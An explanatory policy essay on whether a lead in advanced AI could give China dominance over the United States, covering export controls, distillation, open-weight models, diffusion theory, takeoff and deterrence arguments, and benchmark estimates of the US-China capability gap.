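# Could advanced AI give China dominance, and how have AI companies used that fear?

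## What the fear is, and the claims it rests on

The United States and China build most of the world's advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Many people in American AI policy expect AI to speed up economic growth, change how armies fight and make countries depend on whoever supplies it. They fear that if China got far enough ahead, the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) could impose its will on other countries. This fear has shaped American trade rules since 2022. AI companies also appeal to it, often when they want something from the US government.

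The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which Congress set up in 2000 to study the security side of trade with China, summed up the fear in *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024). It wrote that whichever country secures a lead in key technologies "will tip the balance of power in its favor" and draw economic benefits "far into the 21st century". The commissioners believed that China's leader, Xi Jinping, had already recognised these potential gains.

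A good deal has to be true for those two sentences to hold. Somebody has to get ahead, being ahead has to yield power, the power has to last for decades, and the Chinese leadership has to want it for purposes that hurt others. The commission also exists to advise Congress, so one more assumption comes along unspoken: that Congress can do something about it. Written out for AI, the claims are these:

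1. Chinese developers can match or pass the best American AI models.
2. A lead in AI converts into economic, military and diplomatic power.
3. The resulting advantage is large enough, and lasts long enough, to count as dominance.
4. The Chinese government would seek that advantage and use it against others.
5. The policy on offer would prevent it.

Each of these claims can be true while another is false. Chinese developers could catch up with American ones without anyone gaining dominance. AI could make its heaviest users rich without letting them dictate to a country with nuclear weapons. Beijing could want supremacy but lack the means to achieve it. The first four claims could also all be true while the proposed remedy, such as a ban on selling chips, does little good.

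Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five claims has an 80% chance of being true if the earlier ones are. The chance that all five are true is then about one in three (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). That is still a high risk when the possible harm is this large. Some policies make sense even if not every claim is true. The United States, for example, has reason to protect its power grid from Chinese hackers whether or not China could ever dominate the country.

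### The terms of the argument

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which its developer tunes by training it on data. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the work of building them. The capability gap is how many months Chinese models lag behind the best American models. In May 2026 Axios reported, in *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China*, a Commerce Department estimate of about eight months for one leading Chinese model.

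Compute means the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run models, measured by total processing capacity. Developers need it to train a model and then continuously to answer users, a stage that the USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026) calls inference. A country short of chips therefore has to trade off building a better model against serving more people with the one it has.

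Export controls are government limits on selling advanced chips, chipmaking tools or related services to China. The limits on tools apply earlier in the supply chain than the limits on chips. The Dutch firm ASML makes all of the world's extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns, and Chinese factories may not buy them. In testimony to a House committee, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) said that the factories instead use an older generation of machines and print each layer in several passes, which spoils more chips and raises the cost of each working chip.

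Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another, so that it cheaply acquires some of the other's abilities. A developer puts many questions to a strong "teacher" model and trains a "student" model to reproduce its answers. Much distillation is ordinary business. CNAS (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gives the example of Black Forest Labs, which distilled its own premium image generator into smaller versions. The dispute is over distillation without permission. In April 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, alleged in a memo covered by ASIS International that Chinese actors were using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to extract the abilities of American models. The student usually ends up weaker than the teacher, according to the USCC glossary, so distillation better explains how a follower stays close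 than how it takes the lead. Chan adds that distillation can't account for all of China's progress, because Chinese laboratories also publish work that American researchers recognise as original.

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Most leading American models are closed, meaning that customers can use them only through the developer's own service, while many leading Chinese models are open. Openness helps a model spread because users pay no licence fee and can adapt it. A developer can cut off a customer of a closed model, but once people have downloaded an open one, nobody can take back their copies or stop them from removing its safeguards.

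The distinction that causes most confusion is between leading in models and leading in use. Diffusion is the spread of a technology into ordinary use across an economy or a military, and a country can be good at inventing and poor at diffusion, or the reverse. Chan told Congress that American models keep a clear lead in overall performance, and that Chinese policymakers care less about reaching human-level general intelligence than about putting AI into factories, hospitals and government offices. If so, who is ahead in models and who is ahead in use are separate questions. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, sets out its own version of the fear in *2028* (2026), and even there, one scenario has China gaining the upper hand by adopting AI faster while its models stay slightly behind.

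### Where the chain could break

The most contested question is how quickly a lead in AI turns into power. Anthropic wrote that a regime with a new military AI capability could field it "in weeks, not years". Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, replied in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* that general-purpose technologies have not spread that quickly. Electricity took decades to change armies, mainly through communications, transport and logistics. Ding also doubts that China is better than the United States at adopting technology, because Chinese businesses take up cloud computing at half the American rate.

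Much of this disagreement is about recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces more capable AI. If that effect is strong, a lead of a few months could widen by itself, and how slowly ordinary firms change might matter less than it did with electricity. Ding accepts that this is possible but still expects organisations to slow things down. Ding's example is an OpenAI team of three engineers who had AI write all their code and for a time spent every Friday cleaning it up. This is early and thin evidence about an economy or an army, but it does show where the delays would come from.

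The case for chip controls also depends on how soon AI will transform national power. The controls slow Chinese developers now, but they also give China a strong reason to build a chip industry that no foreign government can cut off. Ding argues in ChinAI that the near-term benefit looks good to anyone who expects the transformation within two years, and much less good to anyone who expects it to take ten. Chan described both effects in testimony: the controls have made large-scale compute harder for Chinese laboratories to get, and Chinese-made chips have grown from a small share of China's AI chip market before 2023 to nearly 41 per cent in 2025. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations gives more weight to the slowdown, calling export controls the only American tool able to slow China's AI development at all (McGuire, Duffy and colleagues, *How 2026 Could Decide the Future of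 Artificial Intelligence*).

Another problem with chip controls as a remedy is that they target frontier training, while part of the feared advantage lies elsewhere. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026) points out that Chinese factories produce industrial data as they use AI, and that open models reduce the compute they need to do so. Even successful controls may therefore leave China free to build an advantage in its physical economy. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, from the research firm Rhodium Group, makes the related criticism that American policy has fixated on chips, cloud services and models while China is positioning itself in other layers.

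Writers also mean different things by "dominance." Some mean a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder impose its will on all rivals. Others mean a big market share. Jessica Brandt, another contributor to the collection by McGuire and colleagues, denies that there is one AI race to win. She distinguishes the contest at the frontier from the contests to adopt AI in national security and to shape international norms, and compares the whole to a decathlon. Different countries can win different events, and winning one doesn't let a country dictate terms to the rest.

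China's conduct often fits two readings of what Beijing wants. In April 2025 Xi called for national self-reliance in AI, from chips to software. The German research institute MERICS, in *China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence*, describes this as a fairly recent turn, since earlier official documents still called for international cooperation, and links it to American attempts to hold China back. A government would want such independence whether it planned to coerce others or feared being coerced itself. China's diplomacy is ambiguous too. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, see a threat in China's campaign at the United Nations over how to govern AI. But the American government also campaigns for its own rules and standards, so the campaign alone doesn't show what China would do if it succeeded.

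### From the 2017 plan to December 2026

- **2017.** China's government published its New Generation AI Development Plan, with the aim of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. That target now turns up in practically every congressional briefing on the subject, as Lin (2026), in *Forged in a Knife Fight*, remarks.
- **October 2022.** The Biden administration restricted exports of advanced AI chips and advanced chipmaking tools to China, and added to the restrictions in 2023.
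- **January 2025.** DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, released an open-weight model called R1. Its app soon overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded on Apple's American store, as The News' *China's open-source dominance threatens US AI lead* recounts. Download charts measure curiosity more than capability, but the episode brought the fear to people who had never heard of export controls.
- **July 2025.** The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, whose opening lines, reproduced in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), describe a race for global dominance and predict that the country with the largest AI ecosystem "will set global AI standards". Donald Trump's preface, which Computer Weekly quoted, made "unquestioned and unchallenged" technological dominance an American aim. One of the three parts of *America's AI Action Plan* concerns getting other countries to adopt American AI.

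By December 2026 Washington had begun to worry as much about Americans depending on China as about China overtaking the United States. In November the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and of the House Select Committee on the CCP reported that American companies, from startups to very large firms, were building products on Chinese open-weight models because these were cheap, adaptable and good enough. They compared the pattern to Huawei, whose low-priced telephone equipment spread through rural American networks before Congress paid $5 billion to remove it. For this version of the fear to come true, Chinese developers need only be close behind and much cheaper.

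The chairmen also wrote that the assumption of a safe six-month American lead had failed in cybersecurity. Their example is a Chinese open-weight model that, in September 2026, could build complete software attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release five months earlier. That gap is close to the assumed six months. The more important difference is that anyone can download the Chinese model and strip out its safeguards, which the chairmen estimate would cost a few thousand dollars in compute.

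Export controls were changing at the same time. The commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (USCC, 2026), dated 18 November, has a chapter on China's "bid to control the AI stack", meaning the layers of technology from chips up to models. But the commissioners also found that China had a considerable shortage of compute, which they attributed mainly to American controls, according to *算力缺口「相當大」！美國會年度報告* (吳, 2026), a summary for the Taiwanese news site Newtalk. Chinese companies had been getting round those controls by renting Nvidia chips in data centres in countries such as Malaysia. The Commerce Department issued a rule against this in the same week, and Nvidia announced that it would stop shipping to China the older data-centre chips it was still allowed to sell there.

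Smuggling remained a problem. *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) values the restricted Nvidia chips held by Chinese companies and the Chinese military at $10 billion. On 2 December Rhodium Group's analysts wrote in *Recursive Self-Denial* that Washington had to choose between bargaining with China over the controls and enforcing them strictly, and would probably settle on something in between.

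### Which evidence bears on which claim

The easiest claim to check is that Chinese developers can catch up, because researchers can give Chinese and American models the same tests and estimate how many chips each country has. But a gap of eight months might be trivial or overwhelming, depending on what a country can do in that time. Theories of how an AI lead becomes power differ on this point, so they have to come before the measurements. Researchers can then use calculations, mathematical models of races, and tabletop exercises in which experts act out a crisis to work out what a theory's assumptions imply, but these methods can't show that the assumptions are true.

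Records of who uses Chinese AI, at home and abroad, help show whether China's AI capability is increasing its economic and diplomatic influence. Procurement notices and reports of hacking help show whether it is increasing China's military power, but armies hide their best work and sometimes publicize poor work. The main evidence of what Beijing wants is Chinese plans, speeches and statements by developers. Governments write plans partly for show, so plans are stronger evidence when the government's actions match them.

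Testing the claim about remedies requires evidence of what happened after a policy took effect, and who makes the argument also matters. Adam Segal, also writing in the collection by McGuire and colleagues, notes that participants in the AI debate regularly invoke China to shape every part of it, from export controls to state regulation. Companies do this through race framing, which presents AI policy chiefly as a contest that the United States must win against China. They have used it in disputes over preemption (a federal law overriding state laws on the same subject) and pacing (deliberately advancing AI more slowly than is possible so that safety work can keep up). Their statements and lobbying records show what they asked for and what they got. A company that profits from a claim may still be right, so the claim should be judged by the same evidence whoever makes it.

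## Theories of how an AI lead would, or would not, become national dominance

Two bodies of theory give roughly opposite answers about how much a lead of a few months in AI would matter. One comes from writers on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the cleverest people. The other comes from research on how earlier technologies, such as electricity, changed the balance of power between countries.

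### The argument for dominance

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in *Superintelligence* (2014). According to Mateusz's *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, Bostrom defined the term as technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". The "it" was an AI project, such as a company or laboratory, rather than a country. According to Brundage's *Superintelligence review*, Bostrom argued that a single project might get far enough ahead of the others to achieve whatever goals it had on a global scale.

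How far ahead the leading project could get depends on how long AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it, a period called takeoff. If takeoff lasts hours, the first project finishes before the second one starts, but if it lasts years, several projects may be taking off at once, with none far ahead. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Pimpale expects language models to need at least months or years, because each new model takes a long time to train, and concludes that a decisive advantage is less likely than in a fast takeoff.

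A single AI project would need a very large productivity gain to dominate the world. In the discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), the AI researcher Paul Christiano considered a team with a billion-dollar budget. If AI made that team 1,000 times more productive, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries, and even at 10,000 times it would have only a modest fraction of world output. Christiano saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional unless its abilities jumped quickly. A country such as the United States, which already produces about a quarter of world output, would not need a thousandfold gain, but its rival would also have an economy, spies and nuclear weapons.

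Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, applied the idea to the United States and China in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts how similar ideas had spread through Washington after ChatGPT's release, but Aschenbrenner spelled out the steps from an AI lead to national dominance.

The argument starts with AI automating AI research. In *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner estimates that the chips in use by about 2027 could run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers. Algorithms had been getting about three times more efficient every year, and he expects these automated researchers to make ten years of such progress in one, which would make algorithms about 100,000 times more efficient. This requires AI to do nearly all of the research, because any tasks left to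 humans would hold up the rest. It also requires enough compute to run the experiments, which Aschenbrenner calls the most important bottleneck. He allows for it by claiming only a tenfold speed-up from a millionfold increase in research labour.

Next, the lead has to widen. Faster research doesn't guarantee this, because a rival six months behind may speed up in the same way six months later. The gap in time then stays the same, but it represents more progress. At ten times the old pace, a six-month lead equals five years of ordinary progress. This step also assumes that the follower can't take a shortcut. Aschenbrenner worries that China can, and argues in *The Free World Must Prevail* that weak security at American laboratories makes it easy to steal their algorithms, or even a finished model.

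In the third step, the acceleration spreads beyond the laboratory. Superintelligent systems would design weapons and solve the remaining problems in robotics, and robots would then build factories that make more robots. Aschenbrenner thinks that economic growth could reach 30 per cent a year or more, and that military technology could go through a century of change in less than a decade. This assumes that building and testing can speed up nearly as much as design. He concedes that robotics might cause a few years of delay and that regulation would slow many civilian uses, but he expects competition to remove such barriers in military production.

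The last step is gaining power that rivals can't counter. Aschenbrenner compares this to the 1991 Gulf War, when an American-led coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died and Iraq lost more than 3,000 tanks. He suggests that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

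A century of progress in a decade is ten times the usual pace. At that pace, a lead of two or three years would be worth 20 or 30 years of ordinary progress, roughly the Gulf War advantage, but a lead of six months would be worth only five. For six months to amount to a Gulf War advantage, military technology would have to advance at 40 to 60 times its old pace, and those advances would have to produce weapons soldiers can use, not just designs. Aschenbrenner says a lead of months could be decisive for a different reason. The first superintelligent systems might be able to shut down an enemy's forces by hacking, threaten its leaders with small drone swarms or design new biological weapons, all before anyone had deployed AI widely. The case for a lead of only months therefore depends on a handful of special weapons, and the Gulf War is little evidence of what those could do.

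The Gulf War also left Saddam Hussein in power for another 12 years. Mateusz argues more broadly that being much stronger often isn't enough to impose one's will, and lists Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq as American failures. Iraq is a debatable example, since the United States eventually removed its government. But those opponents were all far weaker than China or the United States is now, and none had nuclear weapons.

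### Nuclear retaliation

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, distinguishes two outcomes that are often both called "dominance". A state with "subnuclear dominance" could project power widely and subdue its adversaries, but nuclear weapons would still deter it. A state with a "strategic monopoly" would escape even nuclear deterrence, leaving its rivals at its mercy. Only a strategic monopoly clearly meets Bostrom's definition.

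A monopoly requires a way around retaliation. Pimpale explains that deterrence works as long as the victim's leaders can order a second strike, enough of their weapons survive to carry it out, and the damage would be more than the attacker will accept. An attacker has to remove at least one of these conditions. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could do this by providing better sensors to find submarines and mobile launchers, tiny drones to sabotage warheads, and robot factories to build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile.

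A missile defence would have to be almost perfect to protect China from a US nuclear attack. Aschenbrenner's example of superior defence is Iran's attack on Israel, in which the defenders reportedly stopped 99 per cent of 300 missiles. The United States has in recent years kept roughly 1,700 nuclear warheads deployed, so if China stopped 99 per cent of them, about 17 would still get through. China would also have to be confident beforehand that its system would do even that well, though it could hardly test it against an attack on that scale.

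Rivals may also act before the monopoly arrives. A government that believes its opponent is about to gain absolute power over it has a strong motive to sabotage or bomb the data centres involved, and *Superintelligence Strategy* warns of such preventive action. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) uses this risk to argue against racing. The belief that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage makes racing attractive, but if rational governments share that belief, it also makes a great-power war more likely. A decisive advantage could still be possible, but the leader would have to survive the period in which everybody can see it coming.

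The advantage must then last. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) identifies this as a separate assumption of what it calls the dominance doctrine, which holds that beyond some point the leader can keep or increase its lead indefinitely. The nearest precedent is the American nuclear monopoly, which lasted only four years, as Graylin points out in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, a critique from the Asia Society. For some years after 1949, the Soviet Union still had few means of striking the United States, and Pimpale recounts that some senior American officers wanted a preventive war while they could still win one. President Eisenhower balked at the number of people it would kill. For this reason Pimpale counts an advantage as decisive only if its holder might plausibly use it. A government that cares less about casualties would be more likely to use one, and more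 likely still if hacking could disarm an enemy without killing many people.

### Ding's argument from diffusion

Jeffrey Ding's book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) is about how earlier technological revolutions changed which country had the leading economy. Ding argues that how widely a country spreads general-purpose technologies matters more to its rise than whether it invents the most important new products and dominates the industries that make them. General-purpose technologies, such as electricity, improve over time and have uses in almost every industry.

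The book tests the two views on three periods. In explaining Britain's rise during the first industrial revolution, Ding puts more weight on machinery than on cotton, which has a leading part in the usual account. Machinery spread through many British trades because the country had plenty of mechanics who could install and adapt it. France had excellent scientists but fewer such mechanics. In the decades before 1914, Germany led the world in chemicals, one of the most advanced industries of the time, but the United States became the leading economy. Ding credits the spread of machine tools and standardised parts across American manufacturing. In the 1980s, many Americans expected Japan to overtake the United States because Japanese companies were winning in consumer electronics and memory chips. Computers then spread more widely through American business than through Japanese business, and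 Japan fell back.

In each of these periods the benefits came decades after the invention, because people had to change how they worked. The first electric power stations opened in the 1880s, but American factories did not see big productivity gains until the 1920s. Factory owners at first only replaced the central steam engine with a central electric motor. The gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and changed the layout of the building. Ding therefore puts more weight on training large numbers of ordinary engineers, who do this kind of work, than on training a few brilliant inventors.

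The slow electrification of armies, which Ding cites against Anthropic, followed a similar path. In *Engines of Power* (2023), Ding and Allan Dafoe found that electrification brought many separate improvements but no single super-weapon, and that it favoured armies that could draw on a strong civilian electrical industry.

Ding's evidence comes from only three periods, and all three concern economic leadership. None shows what would happen if one country got a weapon that could disarm the others. Nuclear weapons, which are not a general-purpose technology, changed world politics within a few years without needing to spread through the wider economy. Ding's cases are therefore good evidence about AI in factories, offices and army logistics, but weak evidence about the special weapons Aschenbrenner relies on when the lead is short.

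### A worked example

Suppose American developers reach a militarily useful capability six months before Chinese developers do. The American armed forces then need five years to absorb it, which means buying it, testing it, training people and reorganising their work around it. The Chinese armed forces need only four years from when their own developers reach it, so they field it six months before the Americans do.

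If absorption instead takes the Americans ten weeks and the Chinese eight, the Chinese are still a fifth quicker, but they field the capability almost six months later. The Americans field it in week 10, while the Chinese get it in week 26 and field it in week 34.

The leader fields the technology first whenever its lead is longer than the extra time it needs to absorb it. If the leader is six months ahead and the follower needs a fifth less time for absorption, they field it at the same time when the leader takes 30 months and the follower takes 24.

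| Leader's absorption time | Follower's absorption time | Leader fields in | Follower fields in | First in the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 weeks | 8 weeks | Week 10 | Week 34 | Leader, by 24 weeks |
| 30 months | 24 months | Month 30 | Month 30 | Neither |
| 5 years | 4 years | Month 60 | Month 54 | Follower, by 6 months |
| 5 years | 6 years | Month 60 | Month 78 | Leader, by 18 months |

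Much of the dispute is about how long countries will take to absorb AI. People who expect absorption to take weeks can treat a six-month lead in models as a six-month lead in power. Those who expect it to take many years will care far more about which country absorbs AI faster, because a modest difference in speed would outweigh the six months.

The last row shows that slow absorption needn't help China. If China is the slower adopter, as Ding suspects, the American advantage grows from six months to eighteen. Diffusion theory by itself doesn't favour either country, so judging who benefits requires evidence about which one is putting AI to use more quickly.

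Fielding something first also doesn't amount to dominance. In the first row, the leader has it for 24 weeks before the follower does. That lead is decisive only if the leader can use it to do something the follower can't undo.

### A race with no finish line

Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official under President Biden, shares Jessica Brandt's objection to the idea of a single race. His Foreign Affairs essay *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) argues that the United States and China are competing in several areas at once: the best models, computing infrastructure, the technologies and standards that other countries adopt, and AI inside robots, factories and weapons. Kahl thinks the most likely result is an "asymmetric" world with two AI powers, in which American companies stay ahead in the most advanced services while Chinese companies spread slightly weaker, cheaper technology and lead in putting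 AI into machines. Kahl and Mitre's earlier *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* counted at least five races, including separate ones for adopting AI in national security and in the economy.

Graylin goes further and doubts that anyone can hold a decisive advantage in software. Rivals copy it, insiders leak it and prices fall, so in Graylin's view the benefits go to whoever deploys AI most effectively. The technology writer Dan Wang, quoted by the Lowy Institute, similarly prefers to talk of winning "the AI future", which would include building more power stations and reviving manufacturing.

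These critics are right that no clear moment will mark the arrival of superintelligence, but their opponents can accept that. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* agrees that there is no threshold at which arriving a week early brings supremacy. Dominance depends instead on the size of the gap between the two countries' systems. If Chinese systems always stay nearly as good as American ones, China is unlikely to lose its power, and the same is true for the United States if its systems stay close to China's. But a gap can become overwhelming without anyone crossing a threshold, and several races can become one if superintelligence turns out to help with all of them. Kahl's argument is therefore strongest if AI keeps improving at roughly its recent pace.

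Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman, a Yale law student who has built AI systems for the government, describe eight possible worlds instead of picking one forecast. In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they ask whether AI will progress to superintelligence or remain "bounded and jagged", whether it will be easy or hard to catch up with a breakthrough, and whether China is racing for the frontier or planning to imitate. Each question has two possible answers, which combine to make the eight worlds.

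| World | AI progress | Catching up | China | What the contest looks like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | An arms race to the frontier |
| 2 | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | The United States alone at the top |
| 3 | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Rapid spread to many countries |
| 4 | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | A brief American window |
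| 5 | Bounded | Hard | Racing | A long innovation race |
| 6 | Bounded | Hard | Not racing | A comfortable American lead |
| 7 | Bounded | Easy | Racing | A race to spread AI systems abroad |
| 8 | Bounded | Easy | Not racing | A contest over deployment, as with 5G |

The fear of full Chinese dominance applies mainly to the first world. In the third, China might get superintelligence, but so would everyone else. In the seventh and eighth, China might supply much of the world with AI, which would bring it influence and opportunities for spying, but not the power to dictate to the United States. In the first world, Sullivan and Feldman would tighten export controls as far as anyone can enforce them, but they think that in the seventh the controls would bring less benefit and might even hinder the spread of American systems.

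None of the framework's three questions covers absorption. A country could build superintelligence that rivals found hard to copy, yet its army could still take five years to use it well. Such a world would fit the top row of the table but might not feel much like an arms race. Sullivan and Feldman also treat runaway self-improvement, where catching up becomes practically impossible, as an extreme case rather than their baseline.

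### Does self-improvement break the historical pattern?

The best reply to Ding is that AI, unlike electric motors, could perhaps redesign the factory around itself. A system able to do any job that people do at a computer could write the connecting software, plan the new layout and train the staff. It could also help to build its own successor. If so, the slow spread of earlier technologies is a poor guide to how fast AI will spread, but each part of this argument needs checking.

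One question is whether automated research would keep speeding itself up. If algorithms become ten times more efficient, the same chips can run ten times as many automated researchers. Progress then speeds up if the next tenfold improvement takes less than ten times as much research effort, and slows down if it takes more. Aschenbrenner roughly estimates that algorithms improved a hundredfold in four years while the research effort at a leading laboratory grew perhaps tenfold, which comfortably meets the condition for acceleration.

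That estimate attributes all of the improvement to researchers. Over the same four years the laboratories also had far more compute for experiments, and if the compute produced part of the improvement, extra researchers working on a fixed stock of chips would achieve less. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* examines this fixed-hardware case, in which progress could be especially fast because it wouldn't have to wait for new chip factories. Aschenbrenner also argues that a millionfold increase in research labour might produce one very large jump even if progress then stalled. Mateusz, however, stresses how little anyone knows about the conditions that self-improvement requires or about its limits. An explosive outcome is possible on these arguments, but they don't establish that it would happen.

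Even if AI speeds up its own development, the leader must still improve faster than its rival, not just faster than it did before. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* notes that a decisive system would have to outpace both existing military forces and other frontier systems being developed at the same time. If the follower starts its own acceleration a few months later, or steals the leader's model, the leader loses its chance at dominance. Strong self-improvement therefore makes theft and copying more important, since a stolen model would give the thief the means to build the next one.

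The reply is weakest on absorption. Aschenbrenner expects AI research to be among the first jobs that AI takes over, because researchers can do all of it on computers and avoid most physical bottlenecks. By the same reasoning, other jobs should take longer. Armies have to manufacture equipment, test it in mud and bad weather, and persuade commanders to trust it. Aschenbrenner himself allows a few years for robotics. That is enough to change the result in the worked example, where the follower overtakes the leader once absorption takes longer than 30 months.

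The limited evidence from the American military suggests delays of this kind. Graylin writes that approving a model for classified national security work can take over 12 months. Twelve months is twice the lead in the example. He also cites reports that American planners used a 20-month-old version of Claude for operations against Iran. But this evidence covers only peacetime procedures and one reported case, and a government that believed it was months from winning or losing everything would presumably waive many of those procedures. Graylin thinks Chinese agencies face far fewer such delays.

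Hacking is the clearest exception. A small team can start using a model that finds and exploits software flaws almost as soon as it gets access, without new factories or a reorganised army. But cyber leads have been short so far, which suggests that a leader would have trouble keeping this advantage. A Chinese open-weight model matched Anthropic's Mythos Preview in building software attacks within five months, and Graylin reports that an OpenAI model already on general sale had equalled Mythos on new benchmarks even earlier.

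## Measurements of the gap between American and Chinese models and chips

The five months between Mythos Preview and the Chinese model that matched it are a capability gap in one skill. Researchers measure the general gap in much the same way. They pick a test score and calculate how much later the first Chinese model reached it than the first American one. If an American model first scores 60 in January and a Chinese model first does in August, the gap is seven months.

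The dates don't usually line up so neatly, because developers release models weeks or months apart and two models rarely get exactly the same score. Suppose American models score 60 in January and 70 in April, and a Chinese model scores 62 in August. The gap is four months if counted from April, when an American model first passed 62, but seven if counted from January. The pseudonymous writer scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers to draw a smooth line through the scores of each country's best models and compare the lines, which in this example gives a gap of a little over six months.

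### Why estimates run from two months to eight

The Commerce Department's estimate of an eight-month gap comes from its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), which tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. In DeepSeek's own results, the model matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, both about two months old at the time. In CAISI's results, it matched GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

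CAISI borrowed its scoring method from school exams. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as a question with a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is then

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A statistical program finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results. CAISI reports ability in points, and every 400 points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 got about 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got about 1,260. That 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so on a task where DeepSeek V4 has a 50 per cent chance, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

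The measured gap depends heavily on which tests are included. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek V4 scored 90 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 96. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test of rewriting programs in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. DeepSeek chose which results to publish, while CAISI committed to its list of tests in advance. Developers can also tune a model to well-known tests or accidentally train it on data containing the questions, but they can't easily do either with a test they have never seen.

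Outsiders can't rerun secret tests, and CAISI belongs to a government with a stake in the answer. But CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond, so it probably wasn't running the model badly. On this evidence, eight months is a better estimate than two of how far DeepSeek V4 trails American models in general ability.

Some analysts give the gap as a percentage. Stanford University's AI Index put it at 2.7 per cent, Caixin Global (2026) reported in April. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 9 per cent in May and 6 per cent in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run newspaper China Daily, gave about 3 per cent in October. Converting these figures into months requires knowing how fast scores on the underlying tests are rising. When models score near the top of an easy test, even a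 large difference in ability comes to only a few points.

Estimates also depend on whether they include unreleased models. In the forum discussion *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, one participant noted that Kimi K2.6, released by the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI in April 2026, slightly beat Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February. That suggests a gap of about two months. Another replied that Anthropic already had Mythos in February, while Moonshot had probably released K2.6 within weeks of finishing it, and put the true gap at about six months. The gap between released models is what matters to customers, but recursive self-improvement depends on the models that laboratories use internally, and outsiders seldom know what those are.

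### Kimi K3 and after

The longest record comes from Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into a single index. Every model that led this index from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months.

Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, used the same index to compare open-weight models with closed ones between January and May 2026. Many of the best open models are Chinese, so the comparison is a rough guide to China's position, although it doesn't compare Chinese and American models directly. The open models were 8 points, or four months, behind. But Epoch AI found that the frontier had been rising by about 14 points a year since late 2024, and at that rate 8 points would take about seven months. Scores at the frontier may have risen faster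 in 2026, or the gap in months may look short because scores jump between releases.

In June the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found it about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, then six months old, and about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, then four months old. Z.ai placed its coding ability between two later Anthropic models, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On PortBench, however, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than even Opus 4.6.

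Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) described a shock in Silicon Valley. K3 ranked first for building the visible part of websites and apps on Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers. The Decoder gives its score as 1,679, against 1,631 for Anthropic's Fable 5 and 1,618 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, K3 scored about 39 per cent, while some American models scored close to 90.

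Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models independently, ranked K3 third on its general index with a score of 57, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and about level with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. CAISI had published results for GPT-5.5 by 1 May, so by this comparison K3 was at least two and a half months behind. Nathan Lambert judged in Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, that the gap had shrunk to perhaps three to five months, from a debated six to nine.

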